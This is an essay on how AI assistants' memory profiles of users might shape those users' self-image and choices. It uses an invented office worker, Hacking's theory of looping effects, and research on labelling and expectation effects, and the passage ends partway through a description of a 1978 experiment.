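# How AI systems' models of their users can reshape who those users become

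## What a user model is and how it could change a person

A user model is the information an AI system stores or infers about a particular user and uses to shape its responses. Online shops, film services and teaching software have kept user models for decades to predict what a customer will buy or identify what a pupil has yet to learn. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now keep them too, carrying facts and inferences about a person from one conversation to the next. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and AI have begun to ask whether people come to see themselves, act or choose in ways that fit a system's model of them, and whether their new behaviour then counts as evidence for the model.

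Ruth, an invented user, works in a city planning office and talks to an assistant most days. In March she mentions that she is dreading a budget presentation because the figures arrived late and she doesn't trust them. In April she dreads another one, to a committee whose chair talked over her last time. The assistant records that she is "socially anxious". In June a colleague invites Ruth to speak at a regional conference. When she asks for help with the reply, the assistant drafts a polite refusal and suggests that she send a poster. When she has to report on a project, it proposes a written memo. This is reasonable advice for someone who is socially anxious, and Ruth mostly takes it. By October she has not spoken to a group in six months. She tells the assistant that she is "not really a presentations person", and it stores that as well.

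An entry like Ruth's is realistic. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined memories ChatGPT had stored about real users. One of their examples describes a user as having "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

### Profiles, personalization, self-concept and preference

The words "socially anxious" are in Ruth's profile, the part of a user model that exists as text or data, such as saved memories or a summary of the user. Dash and colleagues distinguish explicit memories, which a user tells the system to keep, from implicit ones, which the system picks out unprompted as likely to be useful later. Ruth's entry is implicit because she never asked for it. Companies offer these profiles as a convenience. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) quotes OpenAI's line "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes" in *Your Chatbot’s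 Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

Personalization means changing a system's output according to its user model. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that the language model behind an assistant was not trained on this user's information. Instead, the information is supplied when the model answers, and makes the answer less generic and more tailored. A researcher can therefore swap one description of Ruth for another without changing the underlying model.

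A person's self-concept is the set of beliefs she holds about her own traits, abilities and values. The literature uses the term loosely. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, starts broadly, with a person's internal concept of who they are, then sorts the papers into six overlapping ways of framing the self. Some treat the self as a set of needs and capabilities, others as an evolving life story. Ruth's belief that she can't hold a room's attention is about a capability, while "I was a shy child and I still am" is closer to a story. A study that measured only one could easily miss a change in the other.

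Finally, a preference is something a person wants or values. It is easy to confuse with a record of what they wanted earlier. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One user described asking for something iced on a hot day and getting a reminder to avoid cold things, based on a stored preference that was out of date.

### The loop and its four links

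What happens to Ruth breaks down into four steps:

1. The system infers a description of her. Two remarks about two particular presentations become a general trait.
2. The system acts on the description, by suggesting posters and memos.
3. Ruth responds. She accepts the suggestions, or ignores them, or gets annoyed and books herself a speaking slot.
4. Her response becomes new data about her, and the description gains or loses support.

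In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) divide the same loop into five stages (observation, inference, personalization, influence and updating) and note that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. The loop resembles the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people change in response to a classification, so that the classification must change too. In Ruth's case, though, the classification can stay the same and look better supported each month.

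The worry that user models could change people is older than chat assistants. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) describes a conflict in every personalized system, which tries to measure the user while changing the surroundings in which it measures her. The paper describes two ways for this to go wrong. In a self-reinforcing loop, the system pushes the user into its category whether or not the category was accurate. The paper's example is a film service that wrongly concludes a viewer likes only science fiction and shows her little else, so she watches science fiction. In the moving target problem, the system may have been right at first, but seeing so much science fiction changes the viewer's taste to, say, documentaries. Personalization can therefore move a user away from the system's description of her as well as towards it.

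Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give the loop a mathematical form, as two systems that feed each other. Write r for Ruth's internal state (her self-concept and her preferences), b for her observable behaviour, m for the assistant's user model and a for its answer. At each step t:

- r(t+1) = f( r(t), a(t), w(t) )
- b(t) = g( r(t), a(t), w(t) )
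- m(t+1) = h( m(t), b(t−1), v(t) )
- a(t) = k( m(t), b(t−1), v(t) )

The terms w and v stand for everything else that affects Ruth and the assistant, such as a hostile committee chair or a software update. The top two lines describe Ruth, and the bottom two describe the assistant, which works from what she did one step earlier. Dean and colleagues count a model of this kind as a real account of mutual shaping only if the system's output, here the answer a, alters the person's internal state in the top line.

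But a, the assistant's answer, also appears in the second line, so it can change what Ruth does without changing Ruth. If the memo is already drafted and the talk is not, she may send the memo even though her wants and her view of herself haven't changed since March. The assistant then records another avoided presentation, which makes the entry "socially anxious" look truer. The same may be true of the science-fiction viewer. So if a profile gets better at predicting someone, that is only weak evidence that the person has changed.

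### Three outcomes that need different evidence

For that reason it helps to keep a changed self-description, changed behaviour and changed preferences apart, even though they will often travel together.

A person's self-description can shift because people form their picture of themselves partly from how others respond to them. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (2026), notes that you may come to consider yourself funny if someone laughs at your jokes. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) describes a similar case in which a person tells a chatbot about an awkward conversation at work and it replies that she was brave, an interpretation she might not have reached alone. A label, meaning a description that someone or something else applies to a person, can also be conveyed without words. Ruth could pick one up without ever opening her saved memories,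 just by noticing that the assistant gives her advice suited to a nervous person. Evidence that her self-description had changed would come from comparing how she describes herself before and after, preferably to somebody other than the assistant, since she might call herself anxious in the chat only to get more useful help.

Behaviour, such as whether a user spoke at a conference, is easier to observe, but it is hard to find behaviour that the assistant did not arrange. If the assistant drafted her refusal to speak, the refusal mostly shows that she accepts its drafts. But if she also stays silent at a residents' meeting that she never mentioned in the chat, the effect has extended beyond the conversation.

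Preferences are the most difficult of the three, because what people choose depends on the options and the effort involved as well as on what they want. Ruth may decline talks and still wish she gave them. To find out whether she has stopped wanting to, someone would have to offer her a talk and a memo on equal terms, with equal help for both, and see which she picks and whether she keeps picking it after the assistant stops making suggestions.

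A change in what people do can also change how they see themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, point to the psychological idea that people infer their own traits partly from watching what they do. After six months of writing memos, Ruth might come to see herself as the kind of person who writes memos, or her view of herself might not change.

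### Two effects that are easy to mistake for this one

Users can pick up an assistant's manner. To test this, Li and colleagues had participants rate their own personality traits before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and compared these ratings with the chatbot's own answers on a personality scale. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examines whether an assistant's values can influence users' values in a similar way. In both cases the influence comes from the assistant's own character, so it would reach even users the assistant knows nothing about.

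Suppose Ruth rates her social anxiety at 4 out of 10, the assistant's own breezy manner would score a 2, and its profile of her implies an 8. If the assistant's traits are rubbing off on her, her score will drift towards 2, as will the scores of everyone else who talks to it. If the user model is changing her, her score will drift towards 8, while the score of a colleague whose profile reads "at ease in front of groups" will drift down. Users therefore become more alike in the first case and less alike in the second, at least where their profiles differ. If the assistant described all its users as thoughtful and capable, both effects could make users more alike, and observation alone could not distinguish them.

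User-model effects can also be confused with ordinary persuasion. An assistant that gives Ruth good reasons to cycle to work may change what she does and even what she wants, without needing a description of her. In their paper on social media, Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of persuasion from manipulation, which exploits a person's vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose. Either may draw on a profile. A company could use the entry "socially anxious" to sell Ruth a self-study course instead of a live class, and the entry would make the pitch more effective. But the pitch would move Ruth towards a purchase, whereas a user-model effect makes a person more like their description.

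### The test

A fairly clean way to test whether a user model changes a person is to vary the system's description of that person, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the person becomes more like the description.

For the experiment, researchers would recruit people like Ruth who have similar views of themselves and randomly assign them to three groups. One group's assistant would have a profile describing the user as "socially anxious", another's would say "at ease in front of groups", and the third's would have no entry on this trait. The underlying model, the topics and the number of sessions would be the same for all. The researchers would then measure participants' self-descriptions, behaviour and preferences outside the chat, immediately and again some weeks later. Planting a false description raises an ethical problem, which the researchers could reduce by choosing between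 descriptions that are both partly true. For example, Ruth dreaded two presentations, but she may well have run a good workshop between them.

Random assignment matters because a profile usually has some basis in fact. If an assistant infers that Ruth is anxious and she later becomes more so, the assistant may have caused the change or only detected an early sign of it. Li and colleagues make the same point about people who grow more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant might be contributing to their isolation, they might be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Li and colleagues recommend varying a single memory practice while keeping other features similar.

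The trial in *Tailored to you* comes close to this design. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people seeking relationship advice to one of three chatbots. One kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third worked from a summary of an intake questionnaire. Everyone talked to their chatbot on five consecutive days, so the trial can separate the effect of personalization from that of repeated conversations. It varies whether the chatbot has a profile and where the profile comes from, but a test for a user-model effect also needs to vary what the profile contains.

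The study also needs to measure whether each person moved towards the assistant's description of them. If half the volunteers move towards "anxious" and the other half towards "at ease", the average change across everybody could be zero. A study that compared only group averages with and without memory might then find no effect, even though each person had moved towards the assistant's description.

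### Why it matters, and when the change is welcome

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people's intentions and interests, relies heavily on short-term approval, such as which of two answers a person prefers or how she rates a conversation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such signals miss slow changes in how people see themselves and how much they direct their own lives. Ruth would probably have rated both the drafted refusal and the memo well, but those ratings would not have captured any slow change in her over the six months.

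An assistant can change its users without harming them. Denton and colleagues list greater confidence and a stronger sense of competence among the immediate benefits of using AI, and Leuenberger allows that a companion may prompt useful self-reflection and a more positive view of oneself. People often ask for advice because they want to change. A teacher who has read a pupil's work and tells her she can manage the harder course may change what the pupil attempts and believes about herself, and the teacher may be right. If Ruth's assistant had stored "presents well when she trusts her figures", it might have suggested that she ask for the data a week earlier and rehearse once. The four links would have been the same, and an experiment would have detected the effect in the same way. The test can therefore establish that a description changed someone, but whether the change harmed them is a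 separate judgement.

Part of that judgement concerns accuracy. *AI-Mediated Self* notes that feeling more capable is different from assessing one's capabilities correctly, and a flattering profile could lead Ruth to enter a committee room unprepared. The teacher's confidence is justified because she has seen the work. Leuenberger observes that an AI companion has access only to what the user chooses to share. The same is true of Ruth's assistant, which has never watched her present and knows about two occasions only because she mentioned dreading them.

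## Looping effects and interactive kinds, and whether user profiles fit the theory

Psychiatrists, too, work largely from what people choose to tell them, and Hacking took many of his examples of the looping effect from their diagnoses. He developed the idea over more than twenty years by studying multiple personality, autism, obesity and child abuse. Philosophers who write about AI now borrow it freely, but Hacking designed it for public categories with many members, and Ruth's entry is a private note about one person.

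### Acting under a description

Hacking gave the first version as a talk at Stanford in 1983 and published it in 1986 as "Making Up People". It rests on a point made by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moving a pump handle up and down is pumping water, and he may also be tapping out a rhythm. He can say why he is pumping water, but if someone asks about the rhythm, he may say he hadn't noticed it. His action is intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so what a person can intend depends on which descriptions they have.

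Hacking added that the available descriptions vary with time and place. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), he writes that the acts open to people depend on these descriptions "in a purely formal way", meaning that the dependence is logical and holds before anyone has influenced anyone. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, recalls Hacking's example of the *garçon de café*, the French waiter whom Jean-Paul Sartre described as playing at being a waiter. Someone serving fries in a McDonald's in Alberta can copy every gesture and still not be a *garçon de café*, because the role doesn't exist there. When a new classification creates such a role, people can live in a way that nobody could before. Hacking called this "making up people".

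An entry in a user's profile will rarely do that. "Socially anxious" was an ordinary description long before Ruth's assistant stored it, and she could already have turned down a talk on those grounds. The assistant picked it from several descriptions that fitted the same two remarks, such as "careful about figures" or "wary of one committee chair". A description can still be new to the person who receives it. If a user had never thought of her tiredness as "burnout", the word may give her a reason to resign. But this is a smaller claim than Hacking's, and it concerns how existing descriptions reach people.

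### Multiple personality

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seemed to switch between distinct selves. The medical literature held only a handful of cases in 1970 and hundreds or thousands by the late 1980s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, an essay on how AI systems classify people. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, divides the episode into five interacting parts:

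- The classification was multiple personality disorder.
- The people were patients whom Hacking describes as unhappy and unable to cope.
- The institutions included clinics, a professional society, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows.
- The knowledge was whatever these institutions taught as fact, true or false. They taught that early sexual abuse caused the condition and that 5 per cent of the population had it.
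- The experts were the professionals who produced this knowledge, judged it and used it on patients.

At first patients had the symptoms that therapists expected, with two or three personalities each. Films and books then changed what everyone expected. Fellows recounts that after a film about a patient known as Eve, who had three personalities, many new patients also had three. A book and a film about Sybil, who had sixteen, came later. Therapists routinely drew out more personalities, and within a decade, by Hacking's account, the average was seventeen. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, which therapists looked for in the next patient. Because therapists also believed that abuse was the cause, patients, in Hacking's words, "obligingly retrieved the memories". Hacking had said in 1983 that there could never be "split bars" for people with multiple personalities, like gay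 bars, but he visited one in 1991.

The American Psychiatric Association renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder" in 1994. Psychiatrists no longer expect patients to have a set of separate personalities, and Hacking reports that patients have stopped coming to them with one.

This is a case history, with no comparison group to show how the same patients would have fared under another diagnosis. Some of the growth must also reflect doctors learning to recognise, or over-recognise, something that was already there. But the number of personalities per patient is harder to explain that way, because it rose and fell with expectations, roughly as one would predict if the expectations were partly responsible.

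Hacking declined to argue about whether the disorder was real. He contrasted two statements, the first being that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers reject this because they think doctors in 1955 missed the cases, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no genuine cases in 1985 either. The second statement is that being a multiple was not a way to be a person in 1955, but was in 1985. By then, people had begun to understand themselves as multiples and to deal with their families and employers as multiples. Hacking believed both statements but needed only the second. His approach is useful for user models because we can ask whether Ruth has come to live as an anxious person without first settling how anxious she was in March.

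In Hacking's account of autism, the people classified did more to change the classification. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943 for a rare condition with a narrow stereotype. Some of the children diagnosed with it grew into adults with full or nearly full command of language, and psychiatrists had to widen the diagnosis to include what they came to call high-functioning autism. Adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in the new description. Hacking thought it absurd to deny that such people existed in 1950, but they did not yet have that way of understanding themselves.

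Labelled people may also fight the label. Hacking's main example is gay liberation, in which gay people took control of a category that doctors and courts had used against them. His theory therefore doesn't predict whether people will come to fit a description or move away from it. This makes the theory realistic but rather hard to test, since it would be compatible with an experiment in which everybody conformed and with one in which half the participants conformed and half rebelled.

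### What the critics dispute

In 1999 Hacking distinguished interactive kinds from indifferent kinds. An interactive kind is a classification that can change the people it covers, because they or those around them know of it and act on it. Quarks are an indifferent kind, since "calling a quark a quark makes no difference to the quark". He suggested that this was a cardinal difference between the social sciences, which mostly study things that can change in response to being classified, and the natural sciences, which study things that don't.

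Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds*, examined the types of feedback that Hacking described and argued that each is compatible with a human kind also being a natural kind, the sort of category that science discovers in nature. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in a 2010 paper on interactive kinds, also challenged the division between human and natural kinds, arguing that such feedback is not confined to human beings. For example, breeders have an idea of a good sheepdog and breed towards it, and the resulting dogs change that idea without being aware of it. The anthropologist Mary Douglas had already raised a version of this objection to Hacking, pointing out that microbes adapt to the drugs people use against them. Hacking replied that the microbes' adaptation does not come from awareness of what people are doing.

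By 2007 he had abandoned the distinction himself: "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." He thought Cooper had missed a more basic problem, that neither human kinds nor natural kinds formed a class clear enough to tell whether the two overlapped. Little of this affects user models, because Ruth's case depends on whether describing people changes them, not on whether sheepdogs count as an interactive kind.

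Jonathan Tsou's objection is more relevant. Tsou (2007) argued that Hacking had conflated two claims, and Tsou (2025), *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, restates the argument. The first claim is that classifications change people, which Tsou calls classificatory feedback and considers ubiquitous. The second is that those changes force a revision of the classification, and only then is there a looping effect. A diagnosis of depression will alter a patient's life, but psychiatrists would have to redefine depression only if a significant number of patients changed in the same way. Tsou argues that categories with a biological basis, among which he counts schizophrenia and introversion, can remain stable despite a great deal of feedback and still support predictions. Introverts, for example, salivate more than extraverts in response to a lemon drop.

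Hacking had partial answers. In "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), which Tsou quotes, he wrote that "biologizing human kinds does not thereby make them immune to looping effects". In his 1999 book, he imagines researchers tracing autism to a single biological pathology. The discovery would not change the pathology, but autistic children and their families would go on changing in response to what others believed about autism. He also describes "biolooping", in which a change in someone's state of mind alters their body. He cites results in which depressed patients improved through behavioural therapy alone and their serotonin levels ended up close to those of people without depression, so a biological marker can change too. None of this shows that every human category is unstable, and Tsou seems right that looping has to be demonstrated case by case.

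By Tsou's standard, most of what happens to Ruth is self-confirming classificatory feedback rather than a looping effect, because her memos give nobody a reason to revise the entry or the meaning of "socially anxious." If the entry was wrong to begin with, the feedback is better called a "self-fulfilling prophecy." Her case would become a looping effect if her response made the description obsolete, for instance if she noticed the cautious advice, signed up for a speaking course and enjoyed it.

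*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann 2020) argues instead that the human kinds that puzzle scientists are often hybrids of an underlying condition and the social status that goes with it. Their members behave unpredictably because some of what they do comes from the condition and some from the status, and researchers mistake one for the other. This distinction applies well to user profiles. Ruth's nervousness is separate from the assistant's treatment of her as nervous, and either can occur without the other. After six months of memos, her record alone cannot show which of them kept her out of the conference.

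The sociological complaint, made by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Samuli Pöyhönen in a 2012 paper, is that "looping" describes a pattern without explaining its cause. They proposed explaining it by the particular social mechanisms that produce it. In the multiple personality episode, patients may have imitated Sybil, therapists may have rewarded each new personality with attention, or people with many personalities may have sought out therapists who believed in the condition. Hacking would hardly have disagreed, since he wrote in 2007 that how people get made up is a question for psychology and sociology, and that the answer would begin with "in many ways". The complaint matters in practice because different causes call for different remedies. Hiding the entry would help Ruth if she changed because she read the words "socially anxious", but it would do nothing if she changed because six months without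 practice made speaking harder.

### Holding a profile against the theory

Ruth's profile supplies a classification and a person, but the other three parts of Hacking's framework are only faintly present. The company that runs the assistant is an institution, but it doesn't gather anxious users in a clinic or put them on television. No clinician has examined Ruth. The assistant's knowledge is a set of general associations about anxious people that its language model learned from training text. Experts presumably wrote some of that text, so the judgement about Ruth carries their authority second-hand, even though none of them made it.

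A private label is weaker than a public one in that other people don't reinforce it. Patients with multiple personality met the idea in the consulting room, on talk shows and among other patients, whereas Ruth's colleagues have never seen her profile and will go on asking her to speak. But people can also challenge a public label. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked for her health insurance card, which carried one photograph and one name, and said that this was the person he was treating. Hacking thought that such a patient would probably become a very different person than she would have under a doctor who believed in the diagnosis. The people who know Ruth can't challenge her profile entry in this way, because they don't know it exists.

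Ten thousand users might have the same profile entry as Ruth and never learn that they share it. By contrast, the people who changed the meaning of "homosexual" could find one another because the label was public, and so could the autistic adults who, Hacking says, talk of an "autism liberation front". Ruth may be able to delete her entry, though, which a psychiatric patient can't do with a diagnosis.

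#### Is a description of one person a kind?

Ruth's profile as a whole isn't a kind in Hacking's sense, because a kind has members, actual or possible, and the profile describes only her. But an entry in it, such as "socially anxious", can name a kind, because it applies to millions of people and carries expectations about all of them. The assistant suggests posters to Ruth because posters suit socially anxious people, though it has never seen her do better with one.

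In his 2007 lecture, Hacking follows John Stuart Mill in separating classifications whose members share many other features from those whose members share little beyond the defining one. Overweight people, he says, have nothing much in common except being rather plump. Autistic people have a wide range of characteristics in common, and he quotes a father who insisted that autism was who his son was, "not just a characteristic". A user profile can contain both sorts of entry. "Dreaded the March budget presentation because the figures were late" records an event and supports few other guesses, whereas "Is socially anxious" supports guesses about parties, phone calls, job applications and holidays. If an assistant acts on all of them, the general entry can change the user in more ways.

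Ruth's case also differs from the multiple personality episode in what the feedback changes. In that episode it changed the meaning of the diagnosis, but with Ruth it changes only whether an existing description applies to her. Tsou's condition that a significant number of people must change in the same way is uninformative for a class of one, where any change is a change in every member. The meaning could conceivably shift too if a company trained its next model on conversations with users whom the current one treats as anxious. For the new model, "socially anxious" might come to mean someone who prefers memos. That would be much closer to what Hacking described, but it would happen across a population of users, and none of the philosophers discussed here offers evidence that it has happened.

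#### Does the person have to know the label?

In 1999 Hacking warned against making too much of people's awareness of how they are classified, although he is often read as requiring it and some of his sentences encourage that reading. A refugee who speaks no English may take on the characteristics of "women refugees" because officials and charities treat her as one. His clearest example is a type of classroom that schools once built for children they described as hyperactive. The desks stood far apart, the walls were bare, curtains covered the windows and the teacher wore a plain black dress. The classification affected the children through the room, even if they had never heard the word. He makes a similar point about autistic children, whose families changed in response to the now largely abandoned theory that cold mothers caused autism.

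In all of these cases, however, somebody knew the classification. Hacking wrote that awareness is more commonly shared by a group than held by one person alone, and he excluded microbes from interactive kinds because they lack it. With an assistant's memory, there may be no person who knows the classification. The system stores "socially anxious" and acts on it, but no teacher or official has read the label, and Ruth may never open the page that shows it. In 1999 Hacking wondered whether people would become aware of how machines were classifying them, but he left the question open.

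The Cosmos Institute's essay fills part of the gap by distinguishing overt classification, which the person knows about, from covert classification, which works through cues and how others treat the person. If everyone defers to a man as an expert, he may start to behave like one without ever being called one. If Ruth infers her label from the advice she gets, she can then accept or resist the label.

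But Ruth may see only a competent draft of a refusal, send it and think no more about it. Hacking mentions a rival view, most bluntly in his 2006 London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, which "would urge that ideas do not change people", and that treatments do. On that view the posters and memos are the treatment, and Ruth's awareness of the category doesn't matter. On Hacking's own view, an effect she never notices looks more like selective breeding, at least until she looks back over her year and decides that she is not a presentations person. She is then applying a description to herself, and can act under it.

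Whether the unnoticed version counts as looping is partly a matter of definition, but an experiment can measure how it differs from the version people notice. In a study that gave users different profiles, researchers could show half the participants their stored entry and hide it from the rest, then ask the second group what they thought the assistant believed about them. Any effect among people who guessed nothing would have to come from the help they received. If only the people who saw or guessed their entry changed, Hacking's emphasis on awareness would seem justified.

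#### Does fast updating weaken the loop?

Psychiatrists took well over a decade to turn multiple personality into a standard diagnosis and then replace it, whereas an AI assistant can rewrite an entry in a user's profile overnight. This speed might protect users, because a wrong description could disappear before anyone had time to grow into it, and a label that changes weekly is hard to conform to.

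Updating quickly protects the user when the new evidence is independent of the assistant, but does harm when the assistant helped to produce it. Suppose that Ruth runs a successful workshop in April and mentions it. An assistant that updates quickly will soften the entry within a day, while one that reviews its memory once a year will keep suggesting posters until the following spring. Now suppose that the assistant hears only about the ten invitations she asked its advice on, and that she declined nine of them using its drafts. It counts each refusal as new support for the entry, and the sooner it records the refusal, the sooner its suggestions become even more cautious.

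A description that is revised often can also last longer than it seems to. The Cosmos Institute's writer looked up the interests that Twitter had inferred for him, which included AI research, Arsenal football club and capybaras. Users can remove labels, but he complains that their changes do not last, because the algorithm keeps testing new categories and strengthening some of them. This makes a profile harder to object to than a diagnosis, which stays the same for longer.

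### Kinds of AI and kinds of AI user

Philosophers who apply Hacking to AI have mostly written about classifications other than the user's profile. Beyer's dissertation, *Social Construction in the Age of AI* (2025), examines new categories such as the virtual therapist, the AI companion and the AI partner. Individuals, communities, institutions and the abilities of the language models all shape these categories through overlapping feedback loops. More boldly, Beyer claims that current general-purpose models take part in these loops directly, as both classifier and classified, whereas a search engine takes part only indirectly. The argument is a pragmatic one based on how the models behave, including their ability to talk about talk and to respond to a situation, and it makes no claim about consciousness.

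A new category such as "AI partner" could change anyone who hears of it, including people whose assistants store nothing, so that half of the argument falls outside the study of user models. The other half, which treats the model as a classifier, does apply to user models. A language model that infers "socially anxious" from two remarks is classifying a person, which is the role Hacking gave to experts. It can do this without understanding what a classification is, and a much simpler program that sorted users into anxious and confident could have some of the same effects. The feedback on Ruth therefore does not depend on Beyer's stronger claim about participation.

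Fellows is more sceptical of AI tools, which she argues are mimics, members of an indifferent kind that their makers designed to pass for an interactive one. Her history runs from "computer" as a job title, held mostly by women by the early twentieth century, to Siri, which Apple launched in 2011 with a female persona. It includes ELIZA, a 1960s program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum publicly explained how it worked, but some users still believed that it understood them.

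Fellows concludes that mimics slow human looping. Someone who resists a label in front of another person may change that person's mind, and enough such encounters can change the category, as they did for "homosexual". A mimic cannot react to the labels people place on it or to those it places on them. Yet people treat these tools as teachers, therapists and friends, which gives the tools a good deal of power to categorise. She expects this to leave people less room to resist or reinterpret labels, and perhaps to slow social progress.

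Fellows was writing in 2023, and an assistant with a memory is more responsive than her argument allows. If Ruth objects to "socially anxious", the assistant can delete the words and change its advice at once, faster than most relatives would. Fellows's argument is stronger when applied to shared meanings. Ruth's objection corrects one record but doesn't change the assumptions about anxious people that the model will bring to the next user. A thousand users could each have the label removed from their own records without changing the category. Fellows gives historical examples but doesn't measure how quickly categories change with or without AI, so her claim that AI slows this change remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

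The labels that people apply to AI users are a third subject. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite Hacking's 1995 account in arguing that institutions have turned users who have long or emotionally involved conversations with AI into a self-validating category. In their account, companies, regulators and clinicians warn that such use is a sign of confusion or vulnerability, and users who hear the warning keep quiet about what they do. Designers favour short exchanges, which makes longer ones hard to sustain. Researchers then see little of this kind of use, and its rarity becomes evidence that it was abnormal all along.

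This fits Hacking's framework much better than Ruth's profile does, because the category is public and has institutions and experts behind it. Hacking describes a similar case in his 1999 book. Researchers turn children who watch television into a category, "the child viewer", parents start to treat their children as child viewers, and the children learn the theories about themselves and react to them. By 1997, the experts at a world congress on the subject, who had once seen these children as passive victims, were presenting them as active.

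Bye and Kuhlmann do not deny that some users come to harm, and they cite evidence that people who use AI expect others to think less of them, but they have not measured the whole loop. One of their examples is also evidence against the idea that the label silences people. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, a decision that they say affected an estimated 800,000 users, many protested in public. Commentators took the protests as proof of dependency, which supports the complaint that objections to the label are treated as evidence for it, but the users had plainly not censored themselves. Users who do go quiet have changed what they let others see, but they may be talking to the assistant as much as ever.

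A warning aimed at everybody is not a user model, but it could become part of one if an assistant stored "emotionally reliant on AI" about a particular person and therefore gave her shorter, cooler answers. She might then confide in it less, and the assistant could record that as an improvement even if she had only started confiding in a different chatbot instead.

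## What research on labels and expectations found about people

Criminologists wrote about people growing into their labels well before Hacking did. In 1938 Frank Tannenbaum argued that a community that treats a young offender as bad helps to make him so: "The person becomes the thing he is described as being." Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, quoted that line and then tested the idea on students who could blast each other with noise. Researchers have since run enough similar studies to estimate the size of these effects in people, and most are smaller than Tannenbaum's sentence suggests.

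### Labelling theory and its critics

Edwin Lemert's *Social Pathology* (1951) distinguished primary from secondary deviance, a distinction that later labelling theorists built on. Primary deviance is an initial breach of a rule. It can have any number of causes, and people can usually explain it away without seeing themselves differently. Secondary deviance is further rule-breaking that results from how others reacted. Lemert imagined a schoolboy who is punished for a prank, then for a clumsy accident, then for something he didn't do. His teacher starts calling him a mischief-maker. He resents it, finds that the role has rewards and begins to play it.

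Ruth has broken no rules, but Lemert's distinction also applies to her. Her dread of two presentations was the initial event. If she turns down a third because she has had six months of advice meant for an anxious person, that is closer to what Lemert called secondary deviance.

Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) shifted attention to the people who make and apply rules. Applying a rule is separate from breaking it, so an innocent person can be labeled and a secret offender can escape the label. Becker also noticed that some labels override everything else known about a person. If respectable employers won't employ a drug addict, he may turn to theft, as they expected. The label can lead to this by removing his alternatives, even if his view of himself never changes.

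In modified labelling theory, which Bruce Link and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s, a label's effect depends even less on how other people act. Everyone grows up learning how the public regards mental patients. This belief does a person little harm until they enter psychiatric treatment, when it begins to apply to them. They then expect rejection, so they hide their history or avoid people who might look down on them, and can lose friends, work and confidence even if nobody has turned them away. In Link's 1987 data, people who expected others to devalue mental patients were more demoralised and more often out of work, but only if they had been in treatment.

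In the 1970s, Walter Gove pressed the standard objection to labelling theory, that it had the order wrong. Psychiatrists mostly admit people who are already ill and courts mostly convict people who have offended, so the illness or the habit, rather than the label, might explain the later trouble. Link's comparison group answers part of this objection because it included people who had symptoms but no treatment. In 1997, he and his colleagues also reported on 84 men they had followed through a year of treatment for mental illness and drug or alcohol problems. The men's symptoms eased, but those who perceived more stigma were still more depressed than the others. This suggests that stigma may have contributed to their depression, though depressed people may also notice more slights.

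Randomised trials address the objection more directly. In 2010 Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials, with about 7,300 juveniles, that compared formal processing by the justice system with diversion, either to a service or to simple release. Processing did not reduce later offending and, if anything, increased it. Earlier behaviour can't easily explain that result, because the juveniles were assigned at random. But the label may not be the only cause, since a court does more to a teenager than label him and some of the diverted teenagers received help.

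A 2007 study by Ted Chiricos and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. Florida judges can put someone on probation for a felony with or without formally convicting them. Among nearly 96,000 people on probation, those formally convicted were more likely to reoffend within two years, even after statistical controls. The label may not explain the whole difference, because judges may have convicted the people who worried them most, and a felony conviction takes away legal rights as well as reputation. On this evidence, the critics are right about where most labels come from, but wrong if they conclude that a label has no effect once applied. Becker himself wrote in 1973 that it would be foolish to think robbers rob people simply because someone has called them robbers.

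### Experiments with false expectations

Experimenters can avoid Gove's objection by assigning labels at random. Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid did this in 1977 with 51 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had never met. Before a ten-minute conversation over headphones, each man received a photograph, supposedly of his partner, that actually showed a different woman, either attractive or unattractive. Judges who didn't know about the photographs then listened to only the women's side of the recordings. They rated the women whose partners believed they were attractive as friendlier and more sociable. The men had been warmer towards these women, who had responded in kind.

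The women knew nothing about the photographs, so a label can evidently change someone's behaviour without their knowing about it. But the experiment ended with the conversation, so it could not show whether any of the women were still friendlier an hour later.

Snyder and Swann put 108 male students into groups of three and followed them into a second encounter. In the first encounter, two men from each group competed in a test of reaction times, and each could distract his opponent with noise at a level from 1 to 6. Beforehand, one of the two read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in, which described either someone cruel and competitive who loved contact sports or someone kind and submissive who wrote poetry. Men who expected a hostile opponent tended to use louder noise, and their opponents retaliated at an average level of about 4.0, compared with 3.1 for opponents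 in the other group.

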